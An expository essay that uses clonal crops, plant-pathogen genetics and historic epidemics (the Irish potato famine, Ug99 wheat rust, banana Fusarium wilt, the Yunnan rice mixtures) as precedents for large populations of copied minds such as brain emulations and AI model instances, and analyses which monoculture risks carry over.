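# Clonal species, crop monocultures and the Red Queen as precedents for copied minds

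## What clones and copied minds have in common

Many plants and some animals can reproduce without sex, and their offspring are genetic copies of a single parent. Farmers rely on this when they grow a new Cavendish banana plant from a shoot of an existing one, or plant pieces of last year's potato tubers. A field may therefore hold thousands of plants with nearly identical genes. Such fields give uniform harvests, but disease has sometimes ruined them all at once.

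People can copy software far more exactly than a plant copies its DNA. If some software amounts to a mind, or does the work of one, very large populations could be copies of a few originals, and the history of clonal crops and animals looks like a precedent. How good a precedent depends on what went wrong with those crops and animals and whether the same causes exist in software.

### Genes, clones and pathogens

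Plants and animals inherit DNA, a long molecule that carries information in the order of four chemical units. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects the organism, usually by specifying how its cells build a protein. The same gene often exists in slightly different versions, called variants, and an individual's genotype is the set of variants it carries. New variants arise by mutation, a change in the DNA that often happens when a cell copies it. Most mutations have little effect, some do harm and a few help.

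Most animals and many plants carry their DNA in paired chromosomes, one of each pair from the mother and one from the father. When these organisms make eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes in each pair line up, break and rejoin with stretches exchanged, and each egg or sperm receives only one chromosome from the pair. This exchange is a form of recombination, the joining of DNA from two different molecules into one, and in sexual species it makes new combinations of gene variants. A mother with two variants at each of twenty genes can in principle produce 2²⁰ genetically different eggs, a little over a million, from those genes alone. Fertilisation then joins an egg to a sperm produced by the same kind of shuffling.

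A clone is an organism, or a group of organisms, descended from one ancestor without sex and so genetically almost identical to it. Plants form clones through runners, tubers and cuttings. Animals more often do so by parthenogenesis, which is reproduction from an unfertilised egg. Aphids and water fleas reproduce this way for much of the year, and a few species of lizard always do. Mutations still occur, so two branches of an old clone slowly become genetically different. Some forms of parthenogenesis also reshuffle the mother's DNA, so her daughters differ slightly from her.

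It is easy to confuse being asexual with being uniform. A pond may hold dozens of different clones of one species of water flea, each reproducing without sex and together quite diverse. Seed companies, on the other hand, make hybrid maize by crossing two inbred lines, so every plant in the field had two parents and yet has nearly the same genotype as its neighbours. A monoculture, as the word is used from here on, is a population in which nearly all members share one genotype, one component or one design. (In farming it often means just a field with a single species in it, however varied the genes.)

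Genotype matters for disease because a host's gene variants partly determine whether a pathogen (a virus, bacterium, fungus or other agent that causes disease) can get in, feed and survive the host's defences. One plant may resist a fungus that kills another plant of the same species a metre away. Biologists often count pathogens as parasites, a broader term for anything that lives on or in a host and harms it.

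### Copied minds and templates

A copied mind is software, either a brain emulation or an AI model, that its operators can duplicate exactly. The template is the stored original they copy. The word "mind" here does not imply consciousness. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, leaves open whether emulations would have mental states, since software that functions enough like a brain could replace a human worker in almost any cognitive task with or without them.

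Human brain emulations are still hypothetical. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) described how someone might make one, which he called an upload. Researchers would first learn how each small unit of a brain, such as a synapse or a cell, changes state in response to the units around it. They would then take apart one person's brain, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the models of the units are good enough, the program will respond to what it sees and hears much as the person did. Nobody needs to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compares the process to porting a program, which means moving it to a new machine without rewriting it from scratch. Copying one upload's state to a second machine would give two identical minds, which would begin to differ as soon as their experiences did.

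Copying AI models is already routine. Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that can then be stored in a file. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone with the file, the supporting software and suitable hardware can start another running copy, or instance, without repeating the training. It also cautions against measuring capacity by counting copies, because each one needs computation, memory and energy, and useful work may depend on local information and permissions that copying doesn't supply.

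For an AI model, the template is the file of weights. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2024), Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that every part of the system that serves Claude loads the same file, that nothing alters the file once it is loaded, and that it comes "each time from a frozen pristine copy". Templates can also outlast their copies. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could run a retired model again. It retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. A company in that position has a reason to run many copies of a few models.

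Exact copies are identical only at the start. An emulation would go on learning and diverge from the other copies. Two instances of an AI model have the same weights, but they can behave differently because they receive different inputs and often generate words with some randomness.

### Where the comparison came from

Writers on shared algorithms borrowed the comparison from farming, partly through computer security, where it had long been common. Near the start of *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) note that a crop monoculture is vulnerable to a single pathogen, and that if every employer screens applicants with the same algorithm, they may all be vulnerable to a single failure. They use the comparison only as a starting point for studying whether a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong.

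Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can draw up its own list, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, yet both make worse hires on average than if both had used their own lists. The proof requires, roughly, that a fresh first choice tends to beat a second choice, and that a firm gains when its rival ranks less accurately. The firm that picks second is worse off with a shared list because it gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own list would give it a new first choice whenever the two lists disagree at the top.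 This harm comes from the loss of independence and doesn't require anything like a crop blight.

Raghavan has since become warier of the crop comparison. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) say that nobody should condemn shared algorithms because of a "quick analogy with agriculture", and after reviewing the objections they find monoculture less of a problem than its critics suppose. They focus on hiring, where critics often complain that a single algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work however many algorithms firms use. Others still find the comparison with biology apt. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) begins its argument about large AI models by describing how genetic diversity protects a population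 against deadly viruses.

Hanson and Shulman, who wrote about populations of copied emulations, also drew on biology, but neither used crops in his argument. Hanson focused on natural selection. He argued that selection changes human values slowly because generations are long, but uploads could multiply as fast as factories built hardware for them, so Darwinian evolution ("this time asexual") would again keep pace with a changing world. His example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If nobody prevents it, she and others like her keep making copies until wages fall close to the least that any such lawyer will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of one person. Hanson thought the same process in other trades might lead to billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads filling almost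 every kind of job.

Hanson (2016) later developed the scenario in a book, *The Age of Em*. He calls an emulation an "em" and all the copies of one original human a "clan", and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. That population would be very concentrated, though still more varied than a field planted with a single genotype.

Shulman argued that copies might sacrifice themselves for their group, as cells do for a multicellular body and social insects do for their colony. An employer could save an emulation at its most productive moment as a template, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Or it could put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of schooling, test them, and use the best performers to build the template for the next generation. Copies that worked for a long time might change their values, so the employer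 would replace them with fresh copies from the same saved state.

### Four claims inside one

The warning that uniformity is dangerous conflates at least four claims. They rest on different mechanisms, and any one of them could be true of copied minds even if the others were false.

One similarity is that all members of a uniform population share the same weakness. The Irish potato famine of the 1840s is the usual example. Suppose a new disease has a one in ten chance of destroying any given variety of a crop, independently of the others. A farmer who plants ten varieties in equal amounts loses a tenth of the harvest on average, and so does a farmer who plants only one. But the farmer with one variety has a one in ten chance of losing everything, while the farmer with ten has a one in ten billion chance. Ignoring contagion, uniformity doesn't change the average loss, but it makes the losses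 happen together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar exposure in AI, where a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can affect everything built on it. Extra copies do not help to catch such a fault. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, notes that AI agents confirming one another's information may be "the same agent wearing different labels", in which case their agreement is weak evidence. The comparison holds for copied minds only if whatever defeats one copy would also defeat most of the others, and would reach them before anyone could repair or replace them.

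A hard frost or a fungus can happen to hit a weakness that a whole population shares. The claim that enemies adapt to whatever is common applies only when the enemy can change. Parasite strains that can infect the most common host genotype find more hosts and leave more offspring, so a genotype that was safe while rare may become a target as it spreads. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse the more common it is, and the Red Queen hypothesis holds that it gives sexual reproduction its advantage. Copied minds would be in the same position if attackers gained most by targeting the most widespread mind, if what they learned was less useful against other minds, and if they improved their methods faster than developers changed that mind.

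Harmful mutations can accumulate in an asexual lineage even without an enemy. Some errors get through when an organism copies its DNA, and a lineage without recombination cannot readily produce a clean genotype from two that carry different faults. The least-damaged individuals may by chance die without offspring, and the lineage then cannot easily return to its earlier state. The claim that copying errors accumulate concerns asexual descent rather than uniformity, so it could hold for a pond full of different clones. It would hold for copied minds only if people made new copies from earlier copies, errors went unnoticed, and no sound template survived.

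The remaining claim is that a uniform population lacks the inherited differences that natural selection needs to adapt it. If every plant in a field has the same genotype and conditions change, no better-suited type is present to spread, so the population has to wait for a useful mutation. Hanson thought a large family of uploaded copies might similarly do badly in creative trades for lack of diversity of thought, although he also expected a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, he argued that emulations that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so an employer that makes only brief copies of a single version could give up much of its innovation.

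The employer Shulman describes, however, deliberately creates variety by training copies in different ways. Variety can also exist without differences between the copies. Hedden and Raghavan show that a single shared algorithm that combines many different ones can do at least as well as the separate algorithms did, though they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice. So the claim applies to copied minds only if their ability to cope with change depends on differences among the copies now running, and neither learning, redesign nor a store of other templates can make up for a lack of those differences.

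## How disease spreads through a genetically uniform crop

Rust fungi, which attack wheat, flax and many other plants, travel as spores on the wind. A spore lands on a leaf, germinates and grows into the tissue. If the plant fails to stop it, the fungus feeds on the living cells and then breaks through the surface in a pustule full of new spores. *Overview and Management of the Most Common Eukaryotic Diseases of Flax* notes that flax rust pustules can cause repeated infections before the fungus forms tougher spores at the end of the season. An epidemic consists of many rounds of this cycle, and its speed depends on how often spores land on plants they can infect.

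### Why one plant resists and another does not

*How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?* (Mikaberidze, McDonald and Bonhoeffer, 2014) describes the contest between plant and pathogen in four steps. Plants have proteins that detect molecules common to many microbes, such as the chitin in fungi, and switch on defences that prevent infection. Pathogens have evolved proteins, called effectors, that suppress these defences. Some plants carry resistance genes, whose proteins detect particular effectors and restore the defence. The pathogen can then escape detection by losing or altering the effector.

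The plant pathologist Harold Flor worked out the genetics of the last two steps in the 1940s by studying flax and flax rust. Under his gene-for-gene rule, as *It's Complicated* explains it, each resistance gene in the plant corresponds to a specific effector gene in the pathogen. The plant detects and resists an infection only if both genes are present; otherwise, disease follows. Geneticists have since found more than 30 such pairs in flax and its rust, according to *Changing the Game*.

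Resistance of this kind works only against some strains of a pathogen. Plant pathologists sort strains into races by which varieties they can infect, and two varieties may each resist the race that infects the other. In a uniform field, all the plants have the same resistance genes, so if one plant detects a fungus, its neighbours usually will too. A race that escapes detection can infect nearly every plant its spores land on.

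### Boom and bust

Breeders like single resistance genes because they give complete protection against the races they detect and are fairly easy to breed into a new variety, as *Toward combining qualitative race-specific and quantitative race-nonspecific disease resistance by genomic selection* points out. Farmers then sow the protected varieties over a wide area. The existing races can no longer infect those fields, but a mutant that has lost one effector may be able to, and it faces almost no competition there. This causes a "boom and bust" cycle, in which farmers widely adopt varieties with an effective gene until the gene fails nearly everywhere at once.

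Farmers in the Americas, Europe and Asia widely adopted wheat with the resistance gene *Sr31* in the 1970s. *Virulence gains in the Puccinia striiformis f. sp. tritici PstS10 lineage* credits the gene with the near disappearance of stem rust in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1999 researchers in Uganda isolated Ug99, the first stem rust race able to infect wheat that relied on *Sr31*. More than 90% of the wheat varieties from around the world tested against Ug99 in 2005 were susceptible, according to *Mapping and Validation of Stem Rust Resistance Loci in Spring Wheat*. By 2014 researchers had identified relatives of Ug99 that overcame three more resistance genes, *Sr24*, *Sr36* and *SrTmp*.

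The world's wheat varieties differ in many genes, yet a single race of a pathogen could infect nine in ten of them. A crop can be diverse in most respects and still be uniform at the few genes that determine whether a particular pathogen can infect it.

Some resistance lasts much longer. *Wheat Rust Diseases* lists several genes, among them *Lr34* and *Sr2*, that protect adult plants against more than one rust and have remained effective for decades. Breeders can also combine several resistance genes in one variety, so that a spore must escape detection by all of them. Both methods protect the crop while leaving it genetically uniform. Mikaberidze and colleagues caution that pathogens can still wear down partial resistance (the kind that slows an infection instead of blocking it), although they do so much more slowly.

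### When a mixture stops an epidemic

Another method is to sow several varieties with different resistance genes in the same field. How well this works depends on the reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections that one infection causes in an entirely healthy crop. If R0 is 4, one infection leads to 4 new ones, then 16, and just over a million in the tenth round, as long as healthy tissue remains. If R0 is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

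The model that Mikaberidze and colleagues use shows how a mixture changes this number. Write H₁, H₂ and so on for the amount of healthy tissue of each variety, β₁, β₂ and so on for the rates at which a given race spreads to each, and μ for the rate at which infected tissue stops producing spores. The average infection then lasts for a time 1/μ, and the race's reproduction number in a healthy field is

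R = (β₁H₁ + β₂H₂ + …) / μ

A variety that the race cannot infect has a β of zero and adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose a race has an R0 of 4 in a pure stand of the variety it infects. If farmers sow that variety in equal shares with three others, each susceptible to a different race, three-quarters of the first race's spores land on plants that resist it. Its reproduction number falls to 4 × 1/4 = 1, so each infection only replaces itself and the race cannot grow. The same holds for the other three races if they also have an R0 of 4. With equal shares and fully specialised races, the number of varieties must therefore be at least R0 to stop the races from growing. Fewer varieties still slow an epidemic a great deal. Two would bring R down to 2, and ten rounds of infection would then turn one infection into about a thousand instead of a million.

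A race that infects all four varieties can use the whole field, so its reproduction number is 4 × (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 4, the same as in a pure stand. A race that infects two of the four has a reproduction number of 2. Each extra variety a race can infect adds 1 to its reproduction number, so natural selection favours every step from infecting one variety to infecting all four.

That race may spread less well, because the effectors it has lost or altered were useful to it. But if it spreads half as well on every variety, its R falls only from 4 to 2, and the epidemic still grows. Its spread would have to fall by three-quarters to bring R down to 1. A mixture can delay the adaptation that ends a boom, since a race must overcome several resistance genes to infect the whole field, but the adaptation can still happen.

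Partial specialisation also weakens a mixture. Suppose there are n varieties in equal shares, and each race spreads on the varieties it is not adapted to at a fraction e of its full rate. Then

R = R0 × [1 + (n − 1)e] / n

With an R0 of 4 and an e of one-tenth, four varieties give an R of 1.3, and six lower it to the threshold of 1. If e is a quarter or more, no number of varieties can lower R to 1. Mikaberidze and colleagues nevertheless find that when each race does best on a different variety, adding varieties reduces total disease across all races.

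The calculation also assumes that a spore is equally likely to land anywhere in the field. Mikaberidze and colleagues consider this reasonable for small plots and for pathogens that travel far on the wind, such as rusts and mildews. When most spores land close to where they started, many fall back on the same plant, and its neighbours' resistance matters less. *Cultivar Mixtures for the Simultaneous Management of Multiple Diseases* (2004) therefore predicted that wheat mixtures would control leaf rust, which is highly specialised and spreads on the wind, better than tan spot, which survives on crop residue and spreads over shorter distances. According to *Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management* (Mundt, 2002), the best-established successes are against rusts and powdery mildews of small grains.

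### The rice trial in Yunnan

The best-known field test took place in Yunnan, in southwest China. Farmers there grew glutinous rice, which fetched a higher price but was very susceptible to the fungal disease rice blast, and hybrid rice, which was much more resistant and made up most of the crop. Zhu and colleagues (2000) report in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* that farmers planted mixtures of the two in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, with monoculture plots for comparison. The scale was important because a small mixed plot still receives spores from the uniform fields around it.

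Farmers in the trial planted four rows of hybrid rice between each row of glutinous rice, according to Berkelaar's (2004) summary. Blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe than in monoculture, and the glutinous rice yielded 89% more. These figures apply only to the glutinous rice, which made up one row in five. The hybrid rice yielded as much per hectare as it did alone, so the mixed fields produced more grain in total. By the end of the second year, the farmers had stopped spraying fungicide.

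The result is consistent with dilution, since a strain able to infect only glutinous rice had a fifth as many suitable rows. But the glutinous rows also stood farther apart, and this spacing might have reduced blast even with nothing planted between them. Zhu and colleagues also suggested that, because glutinous rice is taller than the hybrid, its heads may have been in conditions less favourable to the fungus. The 94% figure is therefore good evidence that this planting system worked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of genetic diversity.

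According to Berkelaar, preliminary results showed that one or a few strains of the fungus dominated the monoculture fields, while the mixed fields held many strains and no dominant one. Blast on the hybrid, already low, had fallen further by the second year. However, not every pair of varieties the researchers tried controlled the disease.

Later experience in Sichuan suggests that some of the extra yield had little to do with blast. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, reports that farmers there tried the method on more than 3,000 hectares in 2001. Drought kept blast low that year even on susceptible rice, but the mixtures still yielded 0.5 to 1.0 tonnes per hectare more than hybrid rice alone. After a rainstorm, the glutinous plants grown alone fell over, but those in mixtures stayed upright.

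### How general the effect is

Few mixtures control disease as well as the one in Yunnan. Mikaberidze and colleagues cite experiments in which mixing barley varieties cut powdery mildew by 9% to 80%, and mixing wheat varieties cut stripe rust by 13% to 97%. In a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), 83% of 161 wheat mixtures exposed to stripe rust had less disease than the average of the same varieties grown separately.

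Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, pooled 102 studies of crops, animals and other organisms. Across 235 crop experiments, mixtures had on average about half as much disease as monocultures. The reduction was 42% when they first averaged the results within each of the 55 crop studies. In experiments on other species, diverse populations had about 20% less parasitism. Surveys of natural populations, where researchers controlled neither diversity nor parasites, showed no consistent relationship between diversity and parasitism.

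The difference between crops and other species has several possible causes. Resistance in crops often depends on single genes with large effects, and researchers usually know which varieties resist which disease before they choose a mixture. The crop experiments therefore show the effect of well-chosen diversity, which is probably larger than the effect of diversity that arises by chance. The crop studies were also mostly of cereals, while the other experiments were mainly on invertebrates and included only three studies of plants. For natural populations, Gibson and Nguyen suggest that parasites may make their hosts more diverse by attacking the common types, which would hide any protective effect of diversity in a survey.

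In *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019) pooled 67 results from 23 studies to test whether genetic diversity also protects hosts other than crops. They found that it generally does. The effect depended on whether the parasite was a microparasite, such as a bacterium or virus, or a larger macroparasite, such as a louse, but not on how many host species the parasite could infect.

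Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, disputes that last finding. He combined the data from both meta-analyses on animals and bacteria, 211 results, and found a statistically significant benefit only against parasites that infect a single host species. The estimates for parasites that infect several species also pointed towards protection, but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The distinction makes sense if protection depends on parasites being specialised, as it does in the mixture model. But in that model, protection depends on how many genotypes a parasite can infect within one species, and the number of species it infects is only a rough guide to that.

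### Why farmers still plant uniform crops

Most of these experiments compare a mixture with the average of its component varieties, but a farmer can plant only the best variety. Suppose disease affects 10% of one variety and 50% of another when each grows alone, and 20% of a mixture of the two. The mixture has a third less disease than the 30% average, but twice as much as the better variety. Planting a mixture makes most sense when each variety is vulnerable to a different race of the pathogen, or when nobody knows which variety will fail next.

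The usual gain in yield is also small. Gibson and Nguyen cite earlier analyses that found a gain of about 2 to 4% across a range of crops, and more where disease is common. Uniform crops suit machines and food processors. Yunnan's farmers harvested by hand and could easily separate the two kinds of rice, which a combine harvester cannot do. The pesticide campaign group PANNA reported that some growers in the US Pacific Northwest avoid this problem by mixing wheats that they can harvest and sell together. Breeders can also create a multiline, a set of nearly identical plants that differ in their resistance genes, but this takes many years of repeated crossing, and the result may not be the best variety for local conditions.

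Mikaberidze and colleagues add that few seed companies or growers have taken up mixtures because they perform too unevenly. In Yunnan, however, interplanted rice moved from trial plots into widespread use, according to Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001) in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*. Whole townships there had planted it together. A farmer who sows a mixture alone bears all the inconvenience, while spores keep arriving from uniform fields next door.

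## Three crop epidemics: potato, banana and maize

In a field trial, researchers can compare a mixed plot with a uniform one, but a historical epidemic offers no such comparison. To judge how much of the damage came from uniformity, we have to ask what else farmers could have planted at the time and whether it would have escaped the disease. Warnings about monoculture regularly cite the potato, the banana and maize, but the answer is different for each.

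### The blight that reached Ireland in 1845

Late blight kills the leaves of potato plants and rots the tubers. Its cause, *Phytophthora infestans*, resembles a fungus but belongs to a separate group, the oomycetes. Europeans had grown potatoes for about three centuries without it. The disease broke out around the ports of Philadelphia and New York in 1843, and in June 1845 it appeared near Courtrai in Belgium. By that autumn it had spread across north-western Europe and the whole of Ireland.

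Irish farmers grew potatoes from pieces of tuber, so each variety was a clone. According to Teagasc (2020), the Irish state's agricultural research body, the main variety in 1845 was the Lumper, which was extremely high-yielding and especially susceptible to blight. Ó Gráda, in *Ireland's Great Famine*, estimates that blight destroyed about a third of the 1845 crop and nearly all of the next one. It eased in 1847, then ruined most of the 1848 harvest. About a million people died, one in eight of the population, and another million or so emigrated.

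An article in the magazine Prospect draws two lessons from the famine, that farmers should not rely on a single crop and that they should plant several varieties of each crop. The second would have helped Irish farmers only if they could have obtained a blight-resistant potato, and there is little sign that one existed in Europe.

Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013), in *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, studied dried potato and tomato leaves collected in Europe and North America between 1845 and 1896, and sequenced the pathogen's DNA from eleven of them. The pathogen had intact genes for four effectors that potatoes with the resistance genes *R1*, *R2*, *R3a* and *R4* can detect, so potatoes with those genes should have resisted it. But breeders did not bring such genes into the crop, from a wild Mexican species, until the beginning of the twentieth century.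 In the potato DNA from the dried leaves, Yoshida and colleagues found relatives of *R3a* but not *R3a* itself. They describe the potatoes of nineteenth-century Europe and North America as fully susceptible. The pathogen could also infect tomatoes, a different species, so it is not surprising that it could infect one European potato after another.

The harvests of 1845 and 1846 fit this picture. Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda, in *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*, bring together estimates for much of western Europe:

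| Place | Fall in potato yield, 1845 | Fall in potato yield, 1846 | Potatoes eaten per person per day before the blight | Death rate in 1847 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 87% | 43% | 0.5–0.6 kg | 30% above normal |
| Netherlands | 71% | 56% | 0.7 kg | 32% above normal |
| Prussia | no figure | 47% | 1.0–1.1 kg | about 40% above normal |
| France | 20% | 19% | 0.5 kg | 4–5% above normal |
| Scottish Highlands | no figure | about 80% | nearly as much as in Ireland | above normal only early in the year |
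| Ireland | about 30% | about 88% | 2.1 kg | more than three times normal |

Belgium lost almost as large a share of its potatoes in 1845 as Ireland did in 1846. Ireland's loss in 1845 was lighter, probably more because the blight arrived late, in September and October, than because of anything about its potatoes.

Potato varieties differed somewhat in their susceptibility to blight. The Lumper was affected most at the start, according to Top Crop Manager's *The Lumper a humble potato that changed history*, and Ó Gráda notes that new varieties gave Irish growers some respite after the famine. However, a reference work on historic Irish potatoes, cited by the farm publisher AgCanada, rates most of the varieties grown before the famine as quite susceptible. A mixture of them might have slowed the blight and saved part of the crop, but farmers had no resistant plants to include. Like the wheat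 varieties that fell to Ug99, European potatoes could differ in many genes and still all lack the few needed to resist the disease.

### From crop failure to famine

Dependence on the potato explains far more of the deaths than dependence on the Lumper variety. The poorest third of the Irish population ate almost nothing else, and a man in that group ate 4 to 5 kilograms a day for most of the year. The potato was already the cheapest food, so when it failed the poor had nothing cheaper to turn to. In most of continental western Europe, potatoes supplied between 10 and 30% of the calories people needed. If consumption had fallen in proportion to the harvest, the average person in Ireland would have lost about 1.8 kilograms of potatoes a day after the 1846 harvest, and the average Belgian about half a kilogram after the much worse Belgian harvest of 1845.

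Belgium suffered too, especially in 1846, when its rye crop fell by half. Excess deaths between 1846 and 1848 may have reached 40,000 to 50,000 in a population of about 4.4 million, or roughly 1%. Vanhaute and colleagues explain that Flanders, the hardest-hit part of the country, escaped a catastrophe on Ireland's scale because its peasants had more varied livelihoods, its villages could organise relief, and the state acted quickly. Belgium banned food exports in September 1845 and bought grain abroad, so bread grain imports doubled and then trebled. In the worst-affected districts, about two-fifths of people received some aid from their local community.

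The Scottish Highlands make a closer comparison with Ireland, because people there ate nearly as many potatoes, lost about as much of the 1846 crop and lived under the same government in London. But deaths in the Highlands rose for only a few months. Far fewer people were at risk, which made relief easier. Highlanders also depended less on a single crop and could find temporary work in the industrial Lowlands. Their landlords handed out food, created jobs and reduced rents. They had more money than most Irish landlords because many of them raised sheep.

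In Ireland the government first relied on public works, which employed 700,000 people in the spring of 1847. The average wage was too low, the scheme did not target the neediest, and it put malnourished people to work outdoors in winter. Soup kitchens replaced the works and fed three million people a day at their peak. Deaths seem to have fallen while the kitchens operated. But when food prices dropped that summer, the government began to treat the famine as a local problem and left most relief to the workhouses, where about a quarter of the excess deaths occurred. Anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the land to qualify for help.

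Ó Gráda concludes that the government's determination to spend little and make Ireland pay must have raised the death toll. Historians still dispute how many lives a better policy could have saved. Vanhaute and colleagues report that some blame British policy above all, while others think the shortage was so large that no government of the time could have prevented a disaster.

The famine ended, but Irish farmers had no reliable defence against the blight until the 1890s, and the potato crop failed badly again in the early 1860s and late 1870s. Those failures brought hardship to the west of the country but no significant rise in deaths. By then, deaths and emigration during the famine years had greatly reduced the population, and those who remained were better off.

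### The lineage behind the blight

The pathogen was itself a clone. Yoshida and colleagues found that the strains in their specimens, collected over half a century on two continents, were almost identical, and they named the lineage HERB-1. Two of these strains differed on average at 0.2 positions in their mitochondrial DNA (the small set of genes outside the cell nucleus), compared with 3.9 for modern strains of a closely related type.

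Plant pathologists had earlier blamed the famine on US-1, a clonal lineage that was dominant outside Mexico and South America until the late 1970s. The two lineages are close relatives that separated in the early nineteenth century, and neither descends from the other.

Saville, Martin and Ristaino (2016), in *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage*, compared 183 historic and modern samples at twelve variable stretches of DNA. They confirmed that a single lineage, which they called FAM-1, caused the early outbreaks in both the United States and Europe. It survived in the United States for almost a century, until US-1 displaced it around the middle of the twentieth century. Saville and colleagues also cite work that found HERB-1's mitochondrial type still living in Mexico and South America, after Yoshida and colleagues had suggested that HERB-1 might be extinct.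 Researchers have not yet agreed whether the famine lineage came from Mexico, from the Andes or from a population already established in the United States.

Whatever its source, the lineage infected potatoes on both sides of the Atlantic and had already ruined the Belgian crop before it reached Ireland, so it did not evolve in Irish fields in response to the Lumper. The famine is therefore a better example of a weakness shared by a whole population than of a pathogen adapting to whatever host is common. While no cultivated potato could detect the lineage's effectors, a mutant without them had no advantage. Adaptation may have come later, once breeders introduced resistance genes. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that US-1 may then have displaced HERB-1 because US-1 had more variation in its effector genes, though they did not find direct evidence of this.

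### Gros Michel and Cavendish

From the late nineteenth century until about 1960, nearly all the bananas in international trade were of one clone, Gros Michel. Fusarium wilt, also called Panama disease, ended its dominance of the export trade. The disease is caused by a soil fungus, *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*, which enters the plant through the roots and blocks the vessels that carry water. The leaves turn yellow and the plant dies.

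Race 1, the strain that attacked Gros Michel, caused the shortage behind the 1920s hit song "Yes! We Have No Bananas", according to *Accessory genes in tropical race 4 contributed to the recent resurgence*. Over the following decades, the strain destroyed the Central American industry built on Gros Michel. *New Geographical Insights of the Latest Expansion of Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense* recounts that the epidemic ended when growers planted Cavendish bananas, which race 1 did not kill.

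Uniformity explains much more of the banana losses than of the potato losses. Growers could obtain a resistant clone, and plantations that switched to it kept producing on infected land. Had exporters grown both clones from the start, they would have lost only part of their crop to race 1.

Still, Gros Michel supported the trade for roughly seventy years, including several decades when the disease was already spreading, and Cavendish has supported it for more than sixty. An exporter who insisted on several clones would have paid for separate handling and marketing every year to avoid a loss near the end. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on costs that can't be determined from the biology, but an assessment of each clone should include its long productive life as well as its collapse.

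The switch replaced one uniform crop with another. Lee (2026), in *Banana threat*, puts Cavendish at about half of the world's banana production and more than 90% of exports. Bananas are therefore fairly diverse worldwide but not in the export trade.

### Tropical Race 4

A strain that kills Cavendish, now called Tropical Race 4 (TR4), appeared in Taiwan in 1967 and spread through South-East Asia and to Australia. *The origin and current situation of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense* (Maymon, Sela and colleagues, 2020) lists Jordan, Lebanon, Israel, India, Pakistan, Oman, Mozambique and Colombia among the other countries it had reached. The Colombian identification, in 2019, was the first in South America. TR4 had affected more than 15,000 hectares of Cavendish on the Philippine island of Mindanao in 2015, according to FreshPlaza's *TR4 disease threatens banana production across global markets*.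 Peru confirmed the disease in 2021 and Venezuela in 2023.

In September 2025 TR4 turned up in Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter. Officials confirmed a second site in July 2026, next to the first in the southern province of El Oro, and the government launched a nationwide contingency plan (Espinoza Gutiérrez, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*, 2026). Teleamazonas' *Alerta por hongo Fusarium en Ecuador* (2026) cites a university study that projects losses of up to 8.3 billion dollars over thirty years if the fungus spreads severely through the country's 340,000 hectares. That is a worst case, and containment seems to be working so far. On 24 September 2026 Agualongo Cruz, in *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*, still reported only the two sites, both under monitoring. Panama, which gave the disease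 its older name, held a drill in July 2026 to prepare for a first detection of TR4 (Newsroom Panama, *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations*, 2026).

The banana fungus TR4 took 58 years to spread from Taiwan to Ecuador, while the potato blight spread from Belgium to Ireland in about three months. Blight spores drift through the air, but TR4 moves in soil on boots, tools and tyres, in irrigation water and in infected plants. Quarantine can therefore delay it for years, even though the farms at risk grow the same clone. Once it arrives, its spores can survive in the ground for more than thirty years, and no treatment eradicates them.

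Cloning also helped spread the disease through infected planting material. When the wilt first appeared in Taiwan, farmers cut down the sick plants and replanted their side shoots, which carried the fungus into new ground. This did not depend on genetic uniformity, since a mixture of many clones propagated the same way would also have spread the disease. Laboratories can avoid spreading the fungus by growing plantlets from clean tissue.

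Genetic evidence indicates that race 1 did not turn into TR4 after growers planted Cavendish, so TR4 does not fit the simplest version of the boom and bust seen in wheat rust. *Accessory genes in tropical race 4* found that all the race 4 strains that infect Cavendish share an origin distinct from that of race 1. *Long-Read Draft Genome Sequences of Two Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Isolates* presents newer genomes of a race 1 and a TR4 strain from China, and also places them in distinct lineages.

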